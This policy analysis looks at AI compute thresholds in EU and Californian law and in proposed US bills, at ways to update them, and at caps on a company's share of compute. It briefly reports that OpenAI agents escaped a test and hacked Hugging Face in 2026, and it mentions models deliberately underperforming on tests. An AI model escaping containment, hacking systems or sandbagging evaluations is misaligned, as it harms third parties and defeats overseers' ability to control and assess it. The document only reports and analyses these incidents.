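Reasoning training teaches a finished language model to work through a problem in many steps before answering, usually by rewarding it for correct answers. Epoch AI compares OpenAI's GPT-4o with o1-high, a reasoning model that OpenAI probably built on it. GPT-4o scored 48% on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, and 50% on the hardest problems in a mathematics test, while o1-high scored 77% and 95%. Epoch AI estimates that the additional training took less than a tenth of the compute used to pre-train GPT-4o. Part of the gain came from letting o1 think for longer. Spending the same compute on more pre-training would have barely changed the scores.

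DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, reported a similar jump for its R1-Zero model, from 10% to 71% on a mathematics competition. The reasoning training used about a fifth as much compute as the pre-training.

A threshold on total compute counts every operation equally. A developer could pre-train a model with 9 × 10^25 operations, then spend a tenth as many on reasoning training, for a total of 9.9 × 10^25. The model would still be just under the American threshold, but far more capable than a 2023 model trained with 9 × 10^25 operations.

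The gap between the compute used for reasoning training and for pre-training may shrink. Epoch AI estimated that developers were increasing reasoning compute tenfold every three to five months, while pre-training compute was growing four to five times a year. If reasoning training starts at just under a tenth of the pre-training total, one more tenfold increase would make the two roughly equal, and after that reasoning training can't grow much faster than the whole compute budget. California's total would count this compute because it includes reinforcement learning, but the rule Heim and Koessler prefer would miss it because it counts only pre-training.

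#### Distillation and other uncounted compute

Distillation trains a small "student" model to imitate the outputs of a large "teacher". An early example, DistilBERT, kept 97% of its teacher's performance with 40% fewer parameters and about 3% of the compute. Distillation has since become standard at the leading companies because small models are cheaper and faster to run. Meta used it to train its mid-sized Llama 4 model alongside a much larger teacher, Behemoth.

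An invented example shows how much the counting rule matters. Suppose a teacher model with a trillion active parameters was trained on 80 trillion tokens, and a student with 50 billion active parameters learns from 15 trillion tokens. By the usual approximation, training takes six operations per parameter per token, two to produce the model's output and four to adjust the parameters. A teacher that only supplies outputs therefore needs two.

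- Training the student: 6 × (5 × 10^10) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 4.5 × 10^24 operations.
- Producing the teacher's outputs: 2 × 10^12 × (1.5 × 10^13) = 3 × 10^25 operations.
- Training the teacher: 6 × 10^12 × (8 × 10^13) = 4.8 × 10^26 operations.

The student's own training compute is below every threshold now in law. Including the compute used to generate the teacher's outputs puts it above the EU threshold, and including the teacher's training compute puts it above the American one. Of the laws described earlier, only the EU's might count the compute used to generate the teacher's outputs.

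Distillation leaves a smaller gap in a FLOP threshold when one company trains both the teacher and the student model. The teacher passes the threshold, so the company already has a frontier developer's duties, and the student escapes only the duties that apply to individual models. The gap is larger when a company distils a competitor's model, because it may never train a model large enough to pass the threshold.

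Generating synthetic data can also take a lot of compute. Microsoft used GPT-4o to write training text for its phi-4 model, which took about 25% as much compute as phi-4's pre-training. Epoch AI regards that as an extreme case. Developers also use models to filter and annotate data, and Kimi K2's developers used them to generate practice environments with tasks, tools and marking schemes. Reward models, which score a model's answers during reinforcement learning, also have to be trained. OpenAI's researchers partly credited such models for their gold-medal result at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, but the usual compute totals leave them out.

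#### More compute when answering

A developer can also improve a model's results without more training by letting it use more compute for each answer. A model with 100 billion active parameters needs about 2 × 10^11 operations per token. An answer of 1,000 tokens therefore takes about 2 × 10^14 operations, and if the model first generates 100,000 tokens of reasoning, the total is about a hundred times as much. The training compute is the same in both cases. Giving a model tools has a similar effect. Epoch AI gives the example of Claude Code, which connects Anthropic's Claude models to files, databases and programming tools, making them much better at writing software.

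Training thresholds cannot account for any of this. Aguirre's cap on how fast a system may run is the only limit from the previous section that would apply to it.

#### What Anthropic disclosed

In December 2026 Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, said that most of the Claude models released that year had used fewer than 10^26 operations. Anthropic is one of the few companies that the American state laws plainly target. If McCandlish counted operations the way the laws do, most of the company's 2026 releases were not "frontier models" under California's definition, and SB 53 did not require it to publish a report with each of them. Anthropic would still be a frontier developer if it had trained, or begun to train, one model above the threshold.

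Claude comes in several sizes, and "most" could refer mainly to the small, cheap ones, so the statement doesn't show whether the most capable Claude model was above or below the threshold. But small models from a leading company can now do things that no model could do when American officials chose 10^26, so the statement fits the trend in algorithmic efficiency. It also gives some reason to suspect that Kumar and Manning's median estimate of 24 models above 10^26 by the end of 2026 is too high.

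### California's law and the Hugging Face break-in

In 2026, AI agents from OpenAI escaped from a test and hacked Hugging Face, a company whose website developers use to share models. California's SB 53 did not cover the hack, according to *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026), though it looked like the sort of event the law was meant for. State officials said the break-in did not meet the law's reporting threshold. OpenAI, which had opposed SB 53, then asked California to strengthen it (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*).

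"Reporting threshold" could mean the 10^26 line or the definition of a reportable incident, but the definition is the more likely explanation. SB 53 requires reports of "critical safety incidents". Broadly, these are incidents in which someone dies or is injured, a catastrophic risk materialises, or a model deceives its developer to get around controls in a way that makes catastrophe materially more likely. Deception does not count if it happens in a test designed to provoke it. A break-in that injures nobody and does less than $1 billion in damage can therefore qualify only under the deception clause. Lowering the compute threshold to 10^25, or to zero, would not change which incidents count.

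State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote the law, argues that Governor Gavin Newsom should have signed Wiener's earlier bill, SB 1047, instead of vetoing it. SB 1047 also set its initial threshold at 10^26 operations, so any advantage it had over the later law would have come from its other provisions.

The later argument over federal law has also centred on harm. Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, wrote in October that the risk thresholds in the company's draft bill came straight from California law and that it was "probably time to re-evaluate" them. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, replied that Hugging Face was now a concrete example in that debate. This does not prove that OpenAI's models used more than 10^26 operations. If they used fewer, the law would have excluded them for that reason too.

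California has a procedure for reconsidering the compute threshold. The California Department of Technology must recommend, by January 1, 2027 and every year after that, whether to update the definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer", according to its *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* page. The department took public comments until June 2026. It had filed no report by August, according to the State of California's *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code* listing.

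The department can only recommend changes. According to the California State Assembly analysis, an earlier version of the bill would have let the state's attorney general adjust by regulation who the law covers. Legislators removed that power, so any change now needs a new statute.

The law also gives the department aims that are hard to reconcile. The definition of a frontier model should apply to models "at the frontier", and a threshold of 10^26 operations will do this less and less well as more models exceed it. But the test should also be simple, developers should be able to tell before training whether they are covered, and outsiders should be able to verify it, all of which a fixed number of operations does well. The three definitions under review don't include that of a critical safety incident, so even a thorough review could leave the Hugging Face gap open.

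### The dispute over 10^25

Most recent proposals for US federal law have kept the states' threshold of 10^26 operations. In its Advanced AI Framework of June 2026, Anthropic (2026) proposed a lower one. Its proposed duties would apply to developers of models that take more than 10^25 operations to train, if they also earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. The duties are heavier than California's and include evaluation by independent experts, a risk report at least every six months and a security programme that covers the whole development process.

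David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, attacked the 10^25 figure when Anthropic's draft bill began circulating in Congress in October. In a post reproduced in 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026), he said some of the ideas could be reasonable for true frontier companies but predicted that the bill would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley". He raised the issue again on November 30, after Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had appealed for federal legislation. EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* reports his objection that 10^25 is about a hundredth of the roughly 10^27 operations of the leading models. Rules meant for the most advanced AI would then fall on smaller firms and independent developers, which would find compliance harder to afford than big companies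 would because its cost is largely fixed.

The hundredfold gap between the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP and Sacks's estimate of 10^27 is real, and it shows how quickly the threshold has gone out of date. When negotiators settled on 10^25 in December 2023, the largest model in Epoch AI's database had used five times that much compute. Sacks's estimate is consistent with Kumar and Manning's median forecast of two models above 10^27 by the end of 2026.

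However, it is a poor measure of how far 10^25 is from the models that matter. If most of the Claude models released in 2026 used less than 10^26 operations, then many of a leading company's models are within a factor of ten of Anthropic's proposed threshold, and a bill with a 10^26 threshold would not have covered them.

The argument about start-ups is weaker still, at least against the June proposal. A start-up with $50 million in revenue could spend $40 million training a model with about 3 × 10^25 operations and have no obligations under the proposal, because it would be far below both financial thresholds. Anthropic had published this part of its answer months before Sacks objected. In an October statement, Cimino defended the draft bill on pre-emption of state law, the power to block models and harm thresholds. Cimino also described the draft as a translation of the framework into legislative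 language, which suggests but does not prove that it still includes the financial test.

Sacks has a better case on the word "eventually". AI revenue is rising quickly across the software industry, and Anthropic's $500 million threshold would rise only with inflation, so many ordinary software companies could pass it within a few years. Whether the law then applied to them would depend on what it means to "develop" a model. A company that adapts a downloaded model has not itself performed 10^25 operations, but its product is a model that took that many to train. California's law resolves this by counting the compute the developer itself used or intends to use. The one-line test in Anthropic's framework does not resolve it, and if a federal bill copied that wording, Sacks's prediction could come true for companies that have never trained a large model.

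Anthropic's other reason for a low line is that the compute needed for dangerous models may fall. The framework suggests that lawmakers may eventually need a threshold based on capabilities, and would have a government agency review the criteria at least once a year.

### Which error matters more

Covering too many models is the more serious long-run error for a law meant to tell officials what the largest developers are doing. The companies with the biggest training runs will pass any of the present thresholds with at least one model, so officials are unlikely to overlook them. But by 2028 the EU's AI Office could face 165 models above its line, most of them well behind the frontier. Their developers would all have to notify the office and either contest the presumption or carry out evaluations. A financial test excludes most small firms but does not reduce the number of models from large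 ones.

SB 53 is also meant to produce evidence about AI risks that later policy can draw on, according to *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on carrying out the law. McCandlish's disclosure is a warning for that aim, because the law produces no evidence about individual models below 10^26 FLOP, even when a company above that threshold makes them.

If the aim is to find dangerous models, missing one is clearly worse than evaluating a model unnecessarily. An unnecessary evaluation costs money, but a model that can help someone build a weapon, made by a developer with no duty to report it, may do much more harm. Such models also become easier to make every year.

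How soon a fixed threshold goes out of date depends on how far it is below the compute used at the frontier. Suppose a dangerous ability first appears in a model trained with 10^27 operations, and the compute needed to reproduce it then falls threefold a year. Developers could reproduce it with less than 10^26 operations after about 2.1 years, and with less than 10^25 after about 4.2. In general, the delay in years is log(F ÷ L) ÷ log(a), where F is the compute used to train the first model with the ability, L is the threshold, and a is the factor by which the compute needed falls each year. Until then, every developer whose model has the ability has to report, and officials can study the ability and prepare.

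Seen this way, the hundredfold gap that Sacks objects to is useful because it gives the public four years' notice instead of two. Distillation from the first model or efficiency gains faster than threefold would shorten both periods. The calculation also assumes that dangerous abilities appear first in the largest models. Epoch AI thinks this will probably stay true of frontier capabilities in general, and gives it as one of several reasons compute thresholds can still be useful.

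A fixed ceiling only gets looser with time, because better methods steadily increase what developers can do below it. Regulators don't face a growing number of models above it, since nobody may lawfully cross it. The hospital group that wanted a harmless model of 3 × 10^25 operations could build an equally good one under MIRI's ceiling of 10^24 after about three years if methods became three times as efficient each year. Anyone trying to build a dangerous model would benefit just as much, unless the same agreement also slowed research into better methods.

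## Ways to keep a threshold current

A legislature can keep a compute threshold current by letting officials revise the number or by writing a formula that updates it automatically. It can also replace the operation count with a measure closer to its concern, such as a model's abilities or the size of the company behind it. The EU and California both rely on revision, and by December 2026 neither had changed its number.

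### Revision by officials

The European Commission can change the AI Act's threshold of 10^25 operations through a delegated act, a regulation it adopts under powers an existing law gives it. This is faster than passing a new law. Article 51(3), in the copy at ai-act-law.eu, directs the Commission to change the threshold when necessary for it to "reflect the state of the art". The European Parliament and the member states' governments then have three months to object, and either can extend this to six.

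The Commission has taken much longer to decide whether to act. It was due to brief member states on its plans in September 2025 (Bertuzzi, 2025, *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold*). France and Germany wanted a higher threshold to ease the burden on their own companies, and experts including the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio also supported a revision. In February 2026, an internal note listed a review of the threshold among the Commission's priorities for the year (LexisNexis, 2026, *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation*). Two months later, the Commission still had not committed to a change, although observers expected tens of models to pass the threshold within months (Bertuzzi, 2026, *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*).

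Keeping the threshold current is difficult partly because Article 51(3) gives two reasons for changing it, and they support opposite changes. Algorithmic improvements let developers reach a given capability with fewer operations, which is a reason to lower the threshold. More efficient hardware, the second reason, lets more companies afford to train a model with 10^25 operations, which is a reason to raise the threshold if officials want to exempt those companies. Heim and Koessler point out that better hardware does not change what such a model can do.

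The two approaches lead to thresholds that differ by a factor of about 500. In December 2023 the threshold was a fifth of the largest known model's compute. Keeping that ratio today, when the largest known model used roughly 10^27 operations, would raise the threshold to 2 × 10^26. To keep covering every model as capable as a 10^25 model of 2023, officials would instead have to lower it to about 4 × 10^23, assuming efficiency has improved threefold a year.

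Heim and Koessler think the Act favours moving the threshold with the frontier, because it defines high-impact capabilities as those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models. They also think a threshold should fall no faster than algorithms improve, because society may get better at defending itself, which would make a given capability less dangerous.

California's procedure is weaker than the EU's because the Department of Technology can only recommend changes. If legislators acted on its first report in 2027, the change would ordinarily take effect in January 2028. At recent growth rates, the largest training run would by then be more than four times its present size.

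SB 53 also directs the department to align its definitions with federal ones as far as the law's purposes allow, according to AGORA's copy. If Congress enacted the 10^26 threshold in the House draft, the department would have a reason to leave California's threshold unchanged, no matter how many models had exceeded it.

SB 1047, which the governor vetoed, had a stronger procedure. The California Legislature's digest of the bill describes yearly regulations through which a state agency would have updated the definition of a covered model, subject to a board's approval. But if the agency missed its first deadline, the original definition, including its compute threshold, would have stayed in force, according to AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)*.

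Governor Gavin Newsom released recommendations for a stronger law in November 2026. They include state safety standards for all AI companies, independent testing throughout development and an emergency power to shut models down, but no new compute figure (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026). If the standards applied to every AI company, the 10^26 threshold would matter less.

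When officials revise a threshold, they can consider evidence that no formula anticipates. American officials repeatedly raised their export limits on fast computers this way. But officials can also delay revisions, or respond mainly to the companies that bear the cost. A legislature could reduce both problems by specifying in advance what evidence justifies a change. Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril*, a 2024 article in an AI policy newsletter, suggests one such rule. Regulators would set the threshold just above the current generation of models, test the next generation for dangerous capabilities, and raise the threshold if they found none.

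### Thresholds that move by formula

#### A fraction of the largest run

Heim and Koessler describe two versions of a frontier-relative threshold. A law could set the threshold at the compute used in the largest training run to date, which would cover only runs that break the record, or at a tenth of that amount, which would also cover close competitors. Either threshold would move without a new decision, but someone would have to know how much compute the largest run used.

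Suppose a law sets its threshold at one tenth of the largest training run, and the largest run on the public record is Company A's, at 10^27 operations. The threshold appears to be 10^26, so Company C, which is planning a model with 2 × 10^26, prepares to comply. But Company B has trained a model with 4 × 10^27 operations that it uses only internally, so the true threshold is 4 × 10^26 and C's model is exempt. C cannot discover this, and the regulator can only if B reports its run.

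Company A can also change other companies' duties by misreporting. If it reports 3 × 10^27 FLOP instead of 10^27, the threshold triples and C's model falls below it, along with any of A's own models between 10^26 and 3 × 10^26. If A reports 4 × 10^26, the threshold falls to 4 × 10^25 and rivals with much smaller models acquire duties. A's largest model stays above the threshold in both cases. An honest outside estimate that is wrong by a factor of two also moves the threshold by a factor of two, and an honest dispute over whether to count synthetic data can have the same effect.

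A legislature could make the threshold knowable by tying it to the largest run *reported to the regulator* and requiring the regulator to publish the threshold every few months. Secret larger runs would leave the published threshold too low, so it would cover too many models rather than too few. Companies might object, because anyone could multiply the published figure by ten to learn the size of the leader's run. Rounding the figure would make that calculation less exact.

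A more serious problem is that a threshold tied to the largest training run eventually exempts models with dangerous capabilities. Suppose an ability to help build weapons first appears in a model trained with 10^27 operations, when the threshold is 10^26. If the largest run and the threshold both grow 4.5-fold a year, a copy of that model would be exempt after about a year and a half, even with no improvement in methods. If the compute needed for the ability also falls threefold a year, the gap between that compute and the threshold shrinks by a factor of 13.5 (4.5 × 3) each year. Developers could then build a model with the ability below the threshold after less than 11 months, compared with 2.1 years under a fixed threshold of 10^26.

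A frontier-relative threshold therefore suits a law about novelty. Officials see each new generation of models first, and their workload stays roughly level, as Kumar and Manning's projection of about 15 new models a year suggests. The threshold is poorly suited to a law about specific dangers, because a model that can help someone make a weapon does not become safer when a rival trains a larger one. Because the record for training compute can only rise, the formula also cannot lower the threshold when methods improve. Heim and Koessler would let regulators override the formula for reasons like this.

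#### A top-N rule

A top-N rule would cover a set number of models, such as the ten with the most training compute. Legislators would choose the number, and the regulator would keep the ranking. Of all the designs, this rule gives the regulator the most predictable workload, but it requires more information than a threshold set as a fraction of the largest run. To know whether a model is tenth or eleventh, the regulator must have accurate compute totals for every model near the cut-off.

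A developer's duties would also depend on what its competitors did next. A model that ranked eighth in March could rank eleventh by September if competitors released three larger ones. Its developer might reasonably ask why it should finish an evaluation that the law no longer required. A developer still planning a model would have to guess the size of its rivals' unfinished training runs. This conflicts with California's aim of letting companies know before training whether the law covers them.

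Companies could also game the ranking. A company that released six slightly different versions of its largest model could fill six of the ten places and push competitors out. Ranking developers by their largest model would prevent this, but the cutoff of ten would still be arbitrary. If twelve developers had models that could help build a weapon, two of them would be exempt.

#### An index of hardware prices

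A threshold tied to hardware prices would keep the cost of reaching it constant. If a dollar buys g times as many operations each year, then:

threshold after t years = starting threshold × g^t

If the amount of compute a dollar buys grew by 30% a year, a threshold of 10^26 FLOP that rose at the same rate would reach 3.7 × 10^26 after five years. With growth of 65% a year, it would reach 1.2 × 10^27. In both cases, a training run at the threshold would still cost about $125 million, so the law would continue to exclude small companies without officials having to update the threshold.

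SB 1047 came close to this design by adding a dollar test to its compute test. In AGORA's copy, the bill covers fine-tuning only if it costs more than $10 million at the average market price of cloud compute when the work starts, with the dollar figure adjusted each year for inflation. The fine-tuning must also use more than 3 × 10^25 operations, which would cost about $37.5 million at the rental price used earlier, so the dollar test would exempt nobody at first. It would start to exempt some developers above 3 × 10^25 operations once operations became 3.75 times cheaper, which would take about five years at 30% a year.

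A price test needs an agreed price, which is hard to find because large customers negotiate discounts and companies that own their chips pay no rent. A chip shortage could also raise rents, so that less compute would meet the threshold and new companies would be covered for reasons unrelated to their models. SB 1047 left the cost calculation to the developer's reasonable assessment.

The index also rises too slowly to keep up with the largest training runs. Most of the growth in training compute comes from bigger budgets, so the largest run would grow 4.5-fold in a year while the threshold rose only 1.3-fold. More and more models would exceed the threshold, though fewer than would exceed a fixed one.

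### Changing what the law measures

#### Effective compute

Effective compute adjusts a model's training total for improvements in methods. Heim and Koessler define it as the training compute a developer would have needed to match the model's performance without those improvements. If efficiency improves by a factor a each year, then:

effective compute = operations used × a^t

where t is the number of years since a chosen reference date. A model trained with 3 × 10^25 operations two years after that date, with methods improving threefold a year, has an effective compute of 2.7 × 10^26. It would be above a threshold of 10^26 *effective* operations, although its raw total is well below 10^26.

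The result depends heavily on the assumed rate, a. If a is 1.7 instead of 3, the same model has an effective compute of about 8.7 × 10^25 and is exempt. A regulator could measure each model's performance directly instead of assuming a general rate. It would then have to choose between average error on text, which is a poor measure of how dangerous a model is, and tests of practical skills, on which scores can jump.

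The regulator would also have to decide when to test. Heim and Koessler cite estimates that fine-tuning, better prompting and similar enhancements can improve a model as much as a five- to twentyfold increase in training compute would. A model that tests far below the threshold could therefore end up far above it after these enhancements.

The table compares the designs, with each threshold starting at 10^26 operations and the largest run at 10^27. The assumptions are that each year the largest run becomes 4.5 times as large, hardware gives 30% more operations per dollar and methods become three times as efficient. The last row is for an ability that initially takes 10^27 operations to produce.

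| Operations | At the start | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed threshold | 10^26 | 10^26 | 10^26 | 10^26 |
| One tenth of the largest run | 10^26 | 4.5 × 10^26 | 2.0 × 10^27 | 9.1 × 10^27 |
| Hardware price index | 10^26 | 1.3 × 10^26 | 1.7 × 10^26 | 2.2 × 10^26 |
| Effective compute, in raw operations | 10^26 | 3.3 × 10^25 | 1.1 × 10^25 | 3.7 × 10^24 |
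| Needed to produce the ability | 10^27 | 3.3 × 10^26 | 1.1 × 10^26 | 3.7 × 10^25 |

Only the effective-compute threshold still covers the ability after three years. But it also covers every harmless model above 3.7 × 10^24 operations. By then, such a model would cost about $2 million to train, so the threshold would exempt few small developers of general-purpose models.

Heim and Koessler recommended in 2024 that regulators not use effective compute, because there was no standard way to measure it and outsiders would need to see a company's confidential methods. AI companies were already using it internally to decide when to run safety tests. Internal use is easier because a company knows its own methods, and a small error only means testing slightly too early or too late.

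#### Capability tests

The most direct fix is to define frontier models by what they can do. The Center for Data Innovation argues that under compute thresholds, two models with identical capabilities can face different rules because one developer used a more efficient method. It wants Congress to have the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a federal body that tests AI models, write a definition based on capabilities relevant to the risks that frontier laws address. CAISI would consult companies when writing the definition and update it regularly.

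DeepSeek seems to be a good example of how a compute threshold can miss a model's weaknesses. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) noted that its latest models would fall below California's threshold, although CAISI had found them far more vulnerable than similar OpenAI and Anthropic models to hijacking (people taking control of a model) and jailbreaking (people getting around its safeguards). These are weaknesses in a model's defences, so a definition based purely on capability could miss them too. A model that is easy to misuse but cannot do much harm may need less attention than a well-defended model that can do a lot of harm.

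Transformer argues for keeping compute thresholds because someone has to decide which models to test. Thorough tests for dangerous capabilities are slow and expensive, and many start-ups, unlike large companies, could not afford them if every new model had to be tested. A compute threshold lets regulators skip models that are very unlikely to be dangerous.

Suppose developers release 1,000 models in a year and a thorough evaluation costs $300,000. Testing all of them would cost $300 million, while testing only the 50 above a compute threshold would cost $15 million. Skipping the other 950 is sensible unless their risks justify spending another $285 million. Cheap automated tests could reduce that extra cost, but Heim and Koessler warn that these are easier to game and that a model may underperform deliberately. Developers also can't test a model's capabilities until it exists, and thieves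 could steal it before the test.

Transformer's argument is weaker on where to put the threshold. It relies on the most capable models also using the most training compute, and it expressly leaves aside what to do when smaller models gain the same capabilities. Anthropic's disclosure that most of its 2026 Claude models used less than 10^26 operations shows why that matters. This is a good reason to lower the threshold, perhaps to 10^25, and then use capability tests to exempt harmless models, but not to test every model. The Center for Data Innovation's proposal would work better as that second stage than as a replacement for the compute threshold.

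The EU AI Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP poses systemic risk, but its developer can contest that presumption. The Commission can also classify a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk, using criteria such as its data and number of users. Heim and Koessler note that the Act presumes a large market impact once a model has 10,000 registered business users in the EU.

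But the EU compares a model's capabilities with those of the most advanced models, so its test has the same defect as a threshold set at a fraction of the largest training run. A developer could argue in 2028 that its model is far behind the frontier, even if the model can do everything that alarmed officials in 2026. A test for a specific ability, such as giving expert help with a biological weapon, would still cover any model that had the ability, however far the frontier had moved. The Center for Data Innovation hopes to keep the number of regulated models small, but this test would not do that, because more models would qualify as the ability became common.

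#### The size of the developer

Size tests use facts about the company, such as revenue or spending, instead of facts about the model. They are easy to check from company accounts and don't depend on training methods. They can also exempt small developers that a low compute threshold would otherwise cover, and which Transformer says should be protected.

A company-size test has different effects depending on whether it narrows a compute threshold or replaces it. California's $500 million revenue test narrows the threshold, because it applies only to companies that have passed 10^26 operations in training a model. If size alone decided coverage, a large AI company's duties could extend to all of its models, including those trained with less than 10^26 operations, while a small company with a dangerous model would have no duties.

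Revenue thresholds can also take effect late. A new company could raise $3 billion, spend $1 billion on a training run and have no customers. California would treat it as a frontier developer, but it would not have to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risk until the year after its revenue passed $500 million. The *California AI Accountability and Worker Protection Act*, a proposed ballot initiative, would cover such a company sooner because it has broader criteria, including raising more than $1 billion for AI development, spending more than $500 million a year on AI research and development, and employing more than 500 people in AI work. The initiative also includes a threshold of 10^26 operations, which a commission could adjust by regulation.

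These dollar figures also go out of date, even when adjusted for inflation, if the industry grows faster than prices. A legislature could instead set the figure as a share of the industry's total revenue, but officials would then have to measure that total.

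## How a percentage cap works and who has proposed one

A share cap limits a company to a set percentage of total compute, so the amount it may hold changes whenever anyone buys or scraps chips. Greg Jensen, who oversees investment at the hedge fund Bridgewater, raised the idea in September 2026. He also suggested closer supervision of any company with more than about 5% of American or global compute.

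### The arithmetic

Suppose everyone except one company holds R units of compute between them, and the cap is a share s of the total. Then:

largest permitted holding = R × s ÷ (1 − s)

Under a 20% cap, a company may hold up to a quarter as much compute as everyone else combined. If it holds 20 of the world's 100 units, it is at the cap and cannot add more until the others do. If the others grow from 80 units to 120, the company may grow to 30, which is 20% of the new total of 150.

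A company's own purchases also enlarge the total, so a company below the cap can add slightly more than its current share suggests. Under a 20% cap, a company with 10 of 100 units can add 12.5 instead of 10, because 22.5 is 20% of 112.5.

| Cap | Most a company may hold for every 100 units held by others | Units others must add before a company at the cap may add one | Fewest possible owners |
|---|---|---|---|
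| 5% | 5.3 | 19 | 20 |
| 10% | 11.1 | 9 | 10 |
| 20% | 25 | 4 | 5 |

The last column applies when the cap covers every owner. If nobody may hold more than a share s of the chips, there must be at least 1/s owners. With five owners and a 20% cap, each must hold exactly a fifth, so any one of them could stop the other four from growing by refusing to buy more.

A percentage cap lets total compute keep growing. If every owner triples its fleet, a company with 20 units out of 100 will have 60 out of 300, which is still 20%. A company at the cap can therefore grow at the same rate as all other owners combined, which is currently fast. Epoch AI estimates that the amount of new compute added each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. The cap restricts only a company that would otherwise outgrow the rest, so it limits dominance without slowing AI development as a whole.

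Several companies can be at the cap at once. If k companies are at the cap and all the smaller owners hold R between them, then:

world total = R ÷ (1 − k × s)

If two companies are each at a 20% cap and smaller owners hold the other 60 units of compute, the total is 60 ÷ 0.6, or 100 units. If the smaller owners add three units, each company may add one. Each company's growth raises the other's limit, but neither can grow if the smaller owners stop buying.

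### Jensen's 5% line

Jensen made his suggestions in an interview with The Information, a technology news site. 杨 (Yang), in *算力已成不可或缺的基础资源，桥水：应对AI算力巨头进行监管*, describes two of them for Chinese readers. Under the first, regulators would label any company with more than a certain share of global or American compute "systemically important" and supervise it more strictly. Jensen gave 5% as an example. Governments use the same label for banks whose failure could damage the whole financial system. The second is a limit on how much compute a company may hold. Jensen considered this acceptable and compared it to position limits, which restrict how large a stake one trader can build up in some financial markets.

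In Yang's account, Jensen uses the 5% figure only for the trigger and gives no number for the ceiling. A 5% ceiling combines his two ideas and would be a much harsher rule than a 5% trigger.

The 5% figure seems to be Jensen's own and not a settled position of his firm. *Greg Jensen*, a profile page on Bridgewater's website, describes the interview as a case for regulating the largest holders of compute like systemically important banks, but gives no percentage. It also describes an August 2026 policy paper by Jensen, chief executive Nir Bar Dea and two colleagues as a call for immediate action against social disruption and catastrophic accidents, and does not mention a limit on compute. Hedgeweek's *Bridgewater calls for AI tax and public ownership to spread benefits* attributes the 5% figure to Jensen, while HedgeCo.Net's *Bridgewater Pitched Policymakers on an AI “Token Tax”* (2026) attributes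 it to Bridgewater.

Jensen's reason is that a few AI companies could control much of the world's compute within a few years. He thinks governments should check the economic and strategic power this would give them. Dylan Patel, founder of the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, goes further and expects Anthropic and OpenAI to control most of the world's usable AI compute by 2028, according to *到2028年，全球大部分AI算力只属于两家公司* from 华尔街见闻 (Wallstreetcn). He expects the industry to add 30 gigawatts of capacity in 2026, 50 in 2027 and 70 in 2028, with the two companies taking half of the additions by the end of 2027. New chips do three to five times as much work per watt as the previous generation, so recent additions outweigh the older stock.

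Patel's forecast would not come true if the two companies took only half of new compute, because they start with less than half of the total stock and would approach a half share but never pass it. Their portion of new compute would therefore have to keep rising in 2028. Even if it does not, each company's share would be far above 5%.

Bridgewater's best-known proposal, a 35% tax on AI usage, would deal with concentration differently. The firm estimates that the tax could raise up to $600 billion by 2030, and would use the money to buy shares in leading AI companies for ordinary citizens. This would spread the profits from AI but leave the same companies in control of the compute. It also fits awkwardly with a cap, because the citizens' shares would be worth more if those companies became dominant. Bridgewater has discussed its proposals informally with policymakers of both parties. HedgeCo.Net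 notes that smoother adoption of AI could benefit the firm's investments, and Bridgewater acknowledges that it would be subject to the taxes and rules it recommends.

A law based on Jensen's remarks would require several more decisions. One is whether the cap is 5% of "American or global" compute, since the smaller American total would give a lower cap. If American compute were three-quarters of a world total of 20 million H100-equivalents, 5% of it would be 750,000, compared with 1 million for 5% of the world total. The law would also have to define "American" as either located in the United States or owned by American companies, and "hold" as either own or use.

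Jensen's ceiling resembles the balance-of-power guarantees described earlier, but it would apply to companies rather than states, and it could work through ordinary corporate records rather than controls inside the chips.

### A limit on a company's own research

Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose a percentage limit intended instead to slow the development of more capable AI by having companies move compute from research to other work, such as serving customers. The limit is a percentage of each company's own compute, so nobody needs to know the world total.

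In their example, a company that is not slowing down spends 66% of its compute on making AI more capable. A company that is slowing down spends 20% on this and 51% on serving customers. The 66% seems to be 64% for research plus 2% for answering customers whose conversations the company later trains on.

The plan has four steps:

1. The company logs every job its chips do, including the chip type, the hours used, and who ran it. For research jobs, it also logs the code and data.
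2. It converts the hours into a common unit and sorts the jobs into capabilities work and everything else. Work that improves both safety and capabilities counts as capabilities work. The company also estimates how much of its compute was idle.
3. It publishes the percentages, perhaps every two weeks, with an estimate of the error and descriptions of about 30 randomly chosen projects that it did not count as capabilities work.
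4. An outside auditor checks the figures.

Dean and Larsen acknowledge that the basic version would not stop a company determined to cheat. They worry particularly about research on outside compute that is never logged and about capabilities work labeled as something else. With further measures, they think auditors could keep the error to about 6% even under heavy pressure. If that means six percentage points, a company reporting 20% could be spending 26%.

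A company can meet Jensen's ceiling but break Dean and Larsen's limit, or the reverse. Google, with a quarter of the world's compute, would exceed a 20% ceiling on world share, but it might meet a 20% limit on research because so much of its compute serves cloud customers and its other products. A small lab with 1% of the world's compute that used two-thirds of it for research would be far below the ceiling but far above the research limit.

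A limit on research share and a cap on world share also have opposite effects on mergers. Suppose a lab uses 660,000 of its 1 million H100-equivalents for capabilities research, then merges with a cloud company that has 4 million and does no such research. The research share falls from 66% to about 13%, although the amount of research has not changed. The research limit would encourage this merger unless it counted only the AI lab's compute, while the cap on world share would discourage it.

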